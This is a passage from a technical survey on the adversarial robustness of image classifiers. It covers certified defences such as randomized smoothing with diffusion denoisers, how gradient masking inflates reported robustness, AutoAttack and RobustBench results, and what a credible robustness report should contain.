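On ImageNet, this method reached 48.0% certified accuracy at a radius of 1.0, compared with 41.0% for the best earlier method with adaptive noise. But a model with σ fixed at 0.5 reached 52.4% at that radius and also did better at radii of 0.5 and 1.5. At a radius of 2.0, a model with σ fixed at 1.0 reached 24.0%, compared with 17.0% for the adaptive one. Adaptive noise is therefore a compromise for builders who want one system to cover many radii. If the threat model specifies a single radius, a fixed σ suited to it is simpler and, in these results, more accurate.

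### Training on noise, or removing it first

An ordinary classifier makes a poor base because it was not trained on such noisy images. With σ = 0.5, the noise on a 224 by 224 photograph has an ℓ2 length of about 194, over a hundred times the certified radius. Cohen and colleagues therefore trained their base classifiers on images with added noise. Training with the same noise level as the vote worked best, and too little noise seemed worse than too much. SmoothAdv, a later method, trains on attacks against the smoothed classifier. It raised certified accuracy on ImageNet at a radius of 0.5 from 49% to 56%.

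*Denoised Smoothing* (2020) avoided retraining an existing classifier by putting a custom-trained denoiser in front of it. The smoothing theorem assumes nothing about the base classifier, so the denoiser and the existing classifier together can serve as the base. The denoisers of the time were too weak, though, and certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 was only 33%.

*(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) replaced the custom denoiser with a publicly available diffusion model and reached 71.1% without training anything. A diffusion model takes an image scaled by √α plus noise with standard deviation √(1 − α), where α depends on the noise level. The program finds the noise level at which (1 − α)/α = σ², multiplies the noisy image by √α, and runs the denoiser. For σ = 0.5 on the model's own pixel scale, α is 0.8.

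Running the denoiser once worked better than the usual long series of small steps. One pass gives a blurry but mostly faithful picture, while the series adds fresh noise at every step and fills in sharp details that weren't in the original. Training on many noise levels also helped. On CIFAR-10 images with noise of σ = 0.5, a classifier was 72.3% accurate when a standard diffusion model, which is trained on many levels, removed the noise, and 60.1% accurate when a denoiser trained on that level alone removed it.

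At high noise levels, even a single pass can add content that was not in the input, sometimes from another class. Carlini and colleagues suggest that this is why their method's certified accuracy was only 13.1% at a radius of 3.0, compared with 23.4% for the best earlier method.

Two later papers fine-tune the classifier on denoised images but choose those images in nearly opposite ways. *Confidence-aware Denoised Fine-tuning of Off-the-shelf Models for Certified Robustness* (2024) uses the classifier's confidence to find and exclude images with invented content. In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) instead train on images chosen to mislead the classifier, which they find by taking a gradient step on the noise before denoising. This follows the min-max pattern of adversarial training, with the noise in place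 of the attack.

In *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing*, Shpilevskiy, Lyu and colleagues (2025) change the denoiser instead, guiding it at each step according to the input. Their proof accounts for every step, and the method improved both certified and clean accuracy on ImageNet.

The table compares certified accuracy on ImageNet at several ℓ2 radii. Each row may combine models with different noise levels.

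| Method | Test images | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on noise (Cohen and colleagues) | 500 | 49% | 37% | 29% | 19% | 12% |
| Diffusion denoiser (Carlini and colleagues) | 1,000 | 71.1% | 54.3% | 38.1% | 29.5% | 13.1% |
| Diffusion denoiser, classifier trained on worst noise (Hedayatnia and colleagues) | 100 | 74% | 64% | 56% | 40% | 29% |

The last row has the highest figures, but each figure has a standard error of four to five points because the test used only 100 images. For comparison, Hedayatnia and colleagues also fine-tuned a classifier on ordinary random noise. It certified 59% at a radius of 1.0 and 39% at 2.0, so searching for the worst noise made a difference of five points at one radius and one point at the other. Fine-tuning clearly helps, but the size of the extra gain from searching for the worst noise is uncertain.

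### Computing cost and the chance of error

Certifying one ImageNet image took Cohen and colleagues 110 seconds on a 2018 graphics card. *RRISE* (2026) puts the total for all 50,000 validation images at over 1,500 GPU-hours. Diffusion models add to this time. The denoiser and classifier used by Carlini and colleagues needed 1.5 seconds per image, so 10,000 noisy copies would take more than four hours. Returning only a label is much faster, taking 0.15 seconds for 100 copies without a denoiser.

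*RRISE* trains a second network to predict the result of the vote and corrects its predictions with a one-time calibration. Such calibration normally assumes that new inputs resemble the calibration data, but an attacker's inputs may not.

*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) replaces much of the sampling with a calculation and reports nearly tenfold faster certification. But the calculation treats the network as linear around each input, which an earlier section showed can be very inaccurate. On CIFAR-10 at an ℓ1 radius of 3.0, the paper reports 81.0% certified accuracy with uniform noise, compared with 29.2% for ordinary sampling with the same kind of noise. Much of this gain probably comes from the approximation, so these figures aren't directly comparable with those from sampled certificates.

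The sampled certificates can also be wrong, though rarely. With α = 0.001, on average up to 50 of 50,000 certificates may state too large a radius. Lowering α reduces this risk and shrinks the radius only slightly. For a unanimous vote of 100,000 copies with σ = 0.5, lowering α from 0.001 to 0.000001 reduces the radius from 1.91 to 1.82. A low α is also sensible for a public service, because each query draws new noise and gives an attacker another chance at a misleading vote.

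### Weak guarantees under ℓ∞

Averaging over Gaussian noise naturally certifies stability within an ℓ2 ball. Researchers have used other noise for differently shaped regions, such as Laplace or uniform noise for ℓ1 changes. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022), a survey, describes uneven noise that certifies stretched regions. For ℓ∞ changes, researchers still usually convert an ℓ2 certificate, since an ℓ2 radius of R covers changes of up to R/√n to each of the n input values.

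On CIFAR-10, covering an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255 requires an ℓ2 radius of 0.43. Carlini and colleagues' fine-tuned smoothed classifier reached a certified accuracy of 65.5% at a radius of 0.5, about the same as the 65.1% that AD-CERT, from the previous section, reached with bounds designed for ℓ∞. The smoothed classifier also had much higher clean accuracy, 91.2% against 79.2%, although it was pretrained on a much larger image collection.

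At 8/255 the result reverses. SortNet certified 40.4%, while the best CIFAR-10 model in the comparison by Sun and colleagues certified 8.8% at a radius of 1.75, just above the required 1.74. On ImageNet, the standard budget of 4/255 requires a radius of 6.09, but smoothing with σ = 1.0 and 100,000 copies can certify a radius of at most 3.81.

Larger images don't solve this. Cohen and colleagues point out that averaging each block of 2 by 2 pixels halves the noise, so an image with twice the width tolerates twice the σ and gets twice the radius. But the larger image also has four times as many values, which doubles √n, so the guarantee per value stays the same.

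### Smoothing or a Lipschitz network

Both methods certify ℓ2 balls, so their results at the same radius are comparable.

| | Randomized smoothing | Lipschitz network |
|---|---|---|
| Network passes for a label | 100 or more | 1 |
| Network passes for a radius | 10,000 to 100,000 | 1 |
| Guarantee | holds with high probability, such as 99.9% | certain, apart from rounding errors |
| Network design | any, including standard transformers | every layer needs a known bound |
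| ImageNet, certified at radius 1.0 | 54.3% (Carlini and colleagues) | 22.4% (LipNeXt) |
| ImageNet, clean accuracy of the same model | 77.1% | 41.0% |

Smoothing is also ahead on CIFAR-10. The largest LipNeXt certified 55.8% at a radius of 108/255, or 0.42, while Carlini and colleagues certified 65.5% at the larger radius of 0.5. Pretraining explains only part of the gap, because a version with a classifier and denoiser trained only on CIFAR-10 still certified 63.8%.

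Brau and colleagues consider the amount of computation and the probabilistic guarantee serious obstacles to using smoothing in practice. The computation is harder to avoid because the certificate covers the vote, not the base classifier. A system certified in the laboratory has no guarantee if it then runs the base classifier once per input. Even 100 passes are too slow for a driving system, where a Lipschitz network is more realistic. For moderating uploads or reading medical scans, a short vote for each label is practical, and the builder can reserve the long vote for inputs where someone needs to know the radius.

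## Testing whether the stability is real and what it cost

The most accurate robust classifiers have no proof of robustness, so people judge them by attacking them. But a failed attack may have missed an input change that would fool the classifier. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) point out in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that a defender has to show that no attack can work, because a critic needs only one that does.

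The gap between accuracy under attack and certified accuracy depends on the model. RobustBench lists a small CIFAR-10 network, built for certification, with 32.64% accuracy under attack at 8/255 and 32.24% certified accuracy. The difference is only 40 of the 10,000 test images, which the attack failed to break but which weren't proven stable. For De Palma's adversarially trained network at the same budget, the gap was about 40 percentage points.

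### Gradient masking

Most strong attacks follow the input gradient to find small changes that cause errors. A model's gradients are masked when such changes exist but the gradients don't lead to them. Developers rarely intend this. A model can do well against a particular attack either because its decision boundary is far from the data or because its gradients are useless to the attack, and the test score looks the same in both cases.

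Defensive distillation, which Nicolas Papernot and colleagues proposed in 2015, is the classic example. They divided the network's scores by a constant during training and removed the division afterward, which left the scores unusually large. With a constant of 20 and two classes, a margin of 5.5 becomes 110, and the probability of the wrong label drops from 0.4% to about 10^−48. As in the earlier linear example, the gradient shrinks with this probability while the decision boundary stays where it was. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds a gradient this small to zero, so the attack has no direction to follow.

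Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner soon defeated the defence with a stronger attack. In *AUTO-ART*, a review of robustness testing, Talluri (2026) treats this as the start of the arms race between defences and attacks.

Large scores can also mask gradients by accident. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) attacked a published CIFAR-10 network whose input gradients were almost entirely zeros. A 100-step PGD attack had little success, but dividing the scores by a constant made the same attack far more successful.

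### Seven of nine defences

Athalye and colleagues tested nine defences that had appeared at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference. All nine papers claimed robustness, without a proof, against attackers with full access to the model. Seven of the defences relied on what Athalye and colleagues call obfuscated gradients, meaning gradient masking that follows from the defence's design. They found three causes:

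- Part of the defence has no usable slope. Thermometer encoding, for example, turns a pixel value of 0.66 into six ones and four zeros. Small changes to the pixel leave all ten digits the same until one of them suddenly flips.
- The defence makes random choices for each input, so a gradient computed for one set of choices is misleading for the next.
- The defence passes the input through a network many times in a row, and the gradient shrinks to nothing or grows out of control along the way.

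To get usable gradients, the researchers replaced the obstructive parts with smooth approximations or averaged over the random choices. They kept their input changes within the limits that the original papers had set. Accuracy fell to between 0% and 9% for six of the seven defences, and to 55% for the seventh, an MNIST defence. The researchers tested random resizing on ImageNet and the other defences in the table on CIFAR-10, all with ℓ∞ changes of up to about 8/255.

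| Defence | Accuracy under attack in the original paper | Accuracy in the new tests |
|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | 80% | 30% |
| Random resizing and padding | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend, which cleans images with a generative model | 46% | 9% |
| Adversarial training by Mądry and colleagues | 45.8% | 47% |

Adversarial training was one of the two defences whose claims held up. Adding thermometer encoding made the network less robust, because the encoding weakened the attack used in training. The designers of random resizing had dismissed a stronger test as "computationally impossible".

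### Warning signs

Athalye and colleagues list five results that suggest an attack isn't working properly:

- A one-step attack fools the model more often than a multi-step attack. The extra steps should help, so the longer search has probably got stuck.
- An attack without gradients, or one computed on a different model, beats an attack with full access. Full access can only add information.
- Some predictions survive an unlimited budget. An attacker without limits can replace the whole picture with one from another class, so accuracy should reach zero.
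- Random changes flip predictions that a gradient-based attack at the same budget couldn't.
- A much larger budget hardly increases the attack's success.

The thermometer paper's results already showed the second sign. Its adversarially trained model kept 80% accuracy under the full-access attack, but only 67% on images altered to fool a different network. The signs that involve the budget are easy to spot on a security evaluation curve that extends far enough.

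A model can show none of these signs and still mask its gradients. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022), Popovic, Paudel and colleagues object that researchers had begun to treat the list of signs as a sufficient test, especially for defences that inject random noise into the network. Athalye and colleagues had themselves warned that the list might miss some cases.

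Well-established methods can also mask gradients. Talluri describes research from 2025 showing that TRADES can do so for some combinations of batch size, learning rate and β. Another study from that year found that defences that clean each image with a diffusion model before classifying it lost most of their apparent robustness once the researchers computed the gradients correctly and sampled enough of the random noise, even when the defence took a majority vote. These problems don't affect the smoothing certificates in the previous section, because their proof doesn't rely on assumptions about gradients.

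### AutoAttack

AutoAttack, which produced most of the robust accuracies in earlier sections, removes one common source of error: badly chosen attack settings. Croce and Hein designed it so that the tester has nothing to tune. It runs four attacks in sequence, and each one tries only the images that the previous ones failed on:

1. APGD, the self-adjusting version of PGD, maximizes the cross-entropy loss.
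2. APGD runs again with a loss that doesn't depend on the scale of the scores.
3. FAB looks for the smallest change that flips the label.
4. Square Attack changes randomly chosen squares of the image and keeps the changes that help, without using gradients.

PGD with a fixed step size usually stops improving after a few iterations, so an attack with 1,000 steps may be hardly stronger than one with 50. APGD starts with large steps and shortens them when progress slows.

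The second loss divides the margin by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores. For scores of 12, 9 and 2, this ratio is 3/10. If a network multiplies all its scores by 20, the ratio is 60/200, which still equals 3/10, so large scores can't mask this loss's gradient the way they did in distillation.

Croce and Hein compared these improvements on 43 models. The strongest fixed-step PGD left an average accuracy of 54.8% with cross-entropy and 50.5% with the new loss. Adjusting the steps lowered these figures to 54.0% and 48.5%. Changing the loss made a bigger difference than improving the steps, so a tester who only runs PGD for longer may miss most of the drop in accuracy that these improvements reveal.

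Researchers ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers. In all but two cases, it produced a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, and for 13 models the difference was more than 10 percentage points. The tests in some of these papers were meant to follow published guidelines.

Running the attacks in sequence also counts failures correctly. Suppose a model classifies all of 1,000 images correctly, and each of two attacks fools it on a different 300. Its robust accuracy is 70% against either attack alone, but 40% against an attacker who can use both. Athalye and colleagues therefore recommend taking the most successful attack for each image before averaging.

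### Tests adapted to the defence

Croce and Hein call AutoAttack a minimal test, because a fixed set of attacks may not work against every defence. A defence therefore also needs testing with an adaptive attack, which someone who knows exactly how the finished defence works designs specifically for it, limited only by the threat model. Athalye and colleagues compare this to a final evaluation on test data. If the builder changes the defence afterwards, the result no longer counts, and the new version needs a new attack.

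Croce and colleagues exclude from RobustBench models whose input gradients are generally zero, models that make random choices, and models that solve an optimization problem for each input. Such models can be robust, and randomized smoothing comes with a proof, but no standard attack measures their robustness reliably.

If Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points after the gradient-based attacks have finished, AutoAttack also displays a warning that the accuracy it reports may be too high. A drop that large means that random search found input changes that the gradient-based attacks missed.

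### Reading the RobustBench standings

In April 2026, the RobustBench table for CIFAR-10 with ℓ∞ changes of up to 8/255 listed 98 robust models and one ordinary model. The selection below includes three methods that add an unusual component to a network. MeanSparse suppresses small deviations of internal values from their average. The Stable Neural ODE model adds a block designed to settle into the same state despite small disturbances. k-Winners-Take-All keeps only the largest internal values in each layer. The last column gives the lowest accuracy that any known attack has produced.

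| Model | Clean | AutoAttack | Best known attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bartoldson and colleagues' largest network | 93.68% | 73.71% | 73.71% |
| The same network with MeanSparse | 93.60% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| Stable Neural ODE | 93.73% | 71.28% | 64.20% |
| k-Winners-Take-All | 79.28% | 18.50% | 7.40% |
| Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The top model makes 110 more errors than the ordinary network on 10,000 unaltered images but classifies 7,371 more images correctly under attack. If all errors are equally harmful, it is the better choice when more than about 1.5% of inputs are attacks.

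The Stable Neural ODE result shows why the last column matters. The model adds a block to an existing network that has 66.56% robust accuracy, so the AutoAttack result suggested a gain of almost five points. But when testers also tried images altered to fool the existing network, accuracy fell to 64.20%, leaving no evidence that the block made the network more robust.

MeanSparse's gains also disappeared under an adapted attack. Under AutoAttack, it appeared to improve the robust accuracy of Bartoldson and colleagues' network by 1.6 points, but an attack adapted to the added component lowered the result to 73.10%, slightly below the original network. On another network, MeanSparse seemed to raise robust accuracy from 71.07% to 72.08%, but the adapted attack lowered it to 68.94%. RobustBench automatically flags the AutoAttack results of the other two methods in the table as potentially unreliable,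 but not those of the MeanSparse networks, so its warning doesn't catch every overestimate.

The k-Winners-Take-All paper reported 52.4% robust accuracy. AutoAttack lowered this to 18.50%, and repeating Square Attack from 30 random starts helped lower it to a final 7.40%.

Corrections this large are rare for plain adversarially trained networks. When Croce and colleagues wrote their paper, researchers had tried many attacks on Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, and the best two differed by only 0.03 points. These scores are still upper bounds, but years of failed attempts to lower them are much better evidence than a single failed attack.

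The newest models in the standings are from 2024, so the list doesn't include Wu and colleagues' 2025 vision transformer, which beats the top-ranked model on both clean and robust accuracy.

### Reinforcement learning: robustness or masking

*Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (Zou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports a large gain in robustness from training a network with reinforcement learning. The network guesses a label for each training image, partly at random, and training makes correct guesses more likely. On CIFAR-10, a six-layer network trained this way had 88.5% clean accuracy, about two points less than an ordinary one. Under a 250-step PGD attack with an ℓ2 budget of 7, its accuracy was 55.8%, compared with 5.0% for the ordinary network.

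Real robustness at this budget would be extraordinary. The budget is 14 times the standard ℓ2 limit on RobustBench, enough for an attacker to change every value in the image by about 32/255, and the network had never trained on altered images.

The table compares it with three other networks. The transfer row shows accuracy on images altered to fool the ordinary network, at the same ℓ2 budget. The last two rows show AutoAttack results, first after its strongest gradient-based attacks and then under Square Attack.

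| Test | Ordinary | Reinforcement learning | Ordinary, adversarially trained | Reinforcement learning, adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, ℓ2 budget 7 | 5.0% | 55.8% | 5.0% | 48.6% |
| Transfer | 5.8% | 8.3% | 9.5% | 30.9% |
| Gradient-based attacks | 13.6% | 13.7% | 21.8% | 35.4% |
| Square Attack | 11.6% | 12.0% | 19.6% | 32.4% |

Without adversarial training, the apparent gain in robustness comes almost entirely from gradient masking. One warning sign is that images altered to fool another network reduce accuracy to 8.3%, while PGD with full access reduces it only to 55.8%. Another is that raising the perturbation budget from 0.5 to 2.0 lowers the network's accuracy under PGD only from 71.2% to 69.1%, while the ordinary network's accuracy falls from 53.9% to 17.6%. AutoAttack removes nearly all of the difference in accuracy between the two networks.

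Zou and colleagues also examined why PGD fails. In the ordinary network, the gradients at successive attack steps point in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8. After reinforcement learning, the similarity is low and sometimes about −0.2, so later steps partly undo earlier ones. The gradients are also about a sixth as large.

They conclude, correctly, that reinforcement learning makes adversarial examples harder to find but doesn't remove them. They still see a practical benefit because many attackers use PGD, but the benefit is small because an attacker can instead train an ordinary network on similar data and use the altered images that fool it. Athalye and colleagues add that making an attack take ten times longer doesn't make a model more robust.

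The combination with adversarial training is more promising because it keeps a lead of about 13 points under Square Attack and 21 points in the transfer test. Some of that lead may come from longer training, since the networks trained with reinforcement learning had 2,000 epochs and the ordinary ones only 100. Square Attack also left every network in the table with 1.8 to 3.0 points less accuracy than the gradient-based attacks did. That gap is far above AutoAttack's 0.2-point warning level, so all four results are probably too high. A comparison with equal training time and attacks adapted to the method would show how much of the gain is real.

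### The loss of clean accuracy

Robustness papers usually report a model's clean accuracy without saying how accurate a similar ordinary model would be. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) calculates the difference for all 186 robust models in four RobustBench categories. It compares each robust model with the best published ordinary model on the same dataset, and with an ordinary model that has the same architecture, or a related one if no figure exists for the exact design.

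| Dataset and budget | Robust models | Mean clean accuracy | Points below best ordinary model | Points below matched architecture | Exact matches only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 12.0 | 7.6 | 7.9 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 7.7 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 29.5 | 17.5 | 14.0 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 17.9 | 8.5 | 8.5 |

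The matched comparison is the better estimate of what robust training costs, because the best ordinary models also benefit from newer designs. The cost is lowest for the mild ℓ2 budget and highest on CIFAR-100, where the model has to separate many similar classes with few images of each. (Some of the paper's figure captions contradict its tables, so readers should rely on the tables.)

Of the 184 models with a match, 94 are matched only approximately, with a proxy, which is an ordinary model with a related architecture. For example, nobody had published an ordinary CIFAR-10 result for WideResNet-70-16, which many of the most robust models use, so Bunzel used the 95.34% accuracy of the smaller WideResNet-40-8. If the larger network would be more accurate with ordinary training, the comparison understates how much accuracy is lost to robust training. In the ℓ2 category, one robust model appears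 to beat its ordinary counterpart by 0.4 points, but that counterpart is a proxy. Every robust CIFAR-10 model with an exact match is at least 0.8 points less accurate than its counterpart.

The last column uses no proxies but covers fewer models, only 9 in the ℓ2 category and 10 on CIFAR-100. The drop from 17.5 to 14.0 points on CIFAR-100 may therefore be due partly to which models remain and partly to better matching.

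Models with the same architecture can still differ in how they were trained. RobustBench's ordinary WideResNet-28-10 has 94.78% clean accuracy, while VanillaBench lists 96.0% for the same architecture, so the accuracy lost to robust training appears 1.2 points larger with the VanillaBench figure as the baseline. Many of the best robust models also trained on millions of additional images that the matched ordinary models didn't have. The fairest baseline would be an ordinary network trained by the same builder on the same data with equal care.

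The averages also include many old models. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 models under ℓ∞ are on average 5.9 points below the best ordinary model, about half the average gap for all 98. On ImageNet the top ten are 13.1 points below. Bunzel selected these models by their AutoAttack scores, so MeanSparse ranks first on its uncorrected score of 75.28%.

The baseline can affect which model is the better choice. The best ordinary CIFAR-10 model in the comparison has 99.5% clean accuracy, 5.8 points more than Bartoldson and colleagues' robust network. If the ordinary model gets every attacked input wrong, the robust one is more accurate overall only when attacks make up more than about 7.3% of inputs. The threshold is 1.5% with RobustBench's ordinary network as the baseline.

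### Other side effects

Robust training changes a network's confidence as well as its clean accuracy. Croce and colleagues found that most networks trained for ℓ∞ robustness were underconfident. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 21 percentage points, compared with 4 for an ordinary network. A simple correction, multiplying the scores by a suitable constant, removed most of the difference.

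Many of these networks were also worse at detecting when an image was unlike their training data, which matters to anyone planning to reject inputs based on the model's confidence. Robustness also differed between classes. Under ℓ∞ attacks, accuracy fell especially sharply for deer, which an average over all ten classes hides.

Robust networks, particularly those trained for ℓ2 changes, were often more accurate than standard networks on images with ordinary defects such as noise or blur. The effect on privacy varied, with some robust networks revealing more than a standard one about which images they had trained on and others revealing less.

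### Mixing a standard and a robust classifier

Combining a standard classifier with a robust one can recover some of the lost clean accuracy. *Improving the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off of Classifiers via Adaptive Smoothing* (Bai, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) does this by taking a weighted average of the two networks' label probabilities. This works because the robust network is usually more confident when it is right than when it is wrong.

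Suppose a classifier averages the outputs of a robust network and a standard network, with weights of 0.6 and 0.4. On an unaltered picture of a cat, the standard network gives "cat" 0.99 and "dog" 0.01. The robust network wrongly scores "dog" higher, at 0.45 to 0.35. The weighted averages are 0.61 for "cat" and 0.27 for "dog", so including the standard network corrects the error.

Now an attacker alters the picture, and the standard network gives "dog" a probability of 1. If the robust network gives "cat" 0.85 and "dog" 0.05, the averages are 0.51 and 0.43, and the system still returns "cat". More generally, if the robust network has weight α, the system is certain to be right when the robust network's probability for the true label exceeds its probability for every other label by more than

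(1 − α) / α

For α = 0.6, the required lead is 0.67. A larger α lowers this requirement but gives the standard network less influence on unaltered images. If the robust network provably keeps the required lead under every allowed change, the mixed prediction is provably stable too. When α is 0.5 or lower, the standard network can always override the robust one, so there is no such guarantee.

Bai and colleagues also trained a third network, adapted from a detector of altered inputs, to adjust the weights for each image. On CIFAR-100, the system reached 85.2% clean accuracy and 38.7% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255. Its clean accuracy was ten points higher than that of any model then listed in the RobustBench category.

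On CIFAR-10, RobustBench lists the mixed system at 95.23% clean and 68.06% robust accuracy. Wang and colleagues' single network, which has the same architecture as the robust half and also used 50 million synthetic images, has 93.25% clean and 70.69% robust accuracy. The mixed system is therefore about two points more accurate on clean inputs and 2.6 points less accurate under attack. If all errors are equally harmful, these figures imply that it gets more inputs right unless attacks make up over 43% of them. That makes it attractive for most applications, provided the builder has the resources to run the extra networks.

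A mixed system needs especially careful testing because its standard half can produce highly confident scores that mask gradients, and an attacker can target the component that sets the weights. MixedNUTS, a later version that needs no additional training, was tested with a form of AutoAttack adapted to the mixture, which lowered its robust accuracy only from 70.08% to 69.71%.

### What a credible robustness report contains

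A reader should be able to check the claim, try to refute it and see what the robustness cost. The report therefore needs:

- a specific claim that names the perturbation set, the budget and the attacker's knowledge, such as 90% accuracy under ℓ∞ changes of up to 8/255 against an attacker with full access
- accuracy under AutoAttack or an equally strong set of attacks, counting an image as a failure if any attack succeeds, together with any warnings
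- the result of at least one attack that someone designed for the finished defence, and of attacks that use no gradients or start from another model
- accuracy at several budgets, including one large enough to bring it to zero
- certified accuracy and the method of proof, if the model has certificates
- clean accuracy beside that of an ordinary model with the same architecture and training data
- the code, all settings and the trained model, so that other people can run their own attacks
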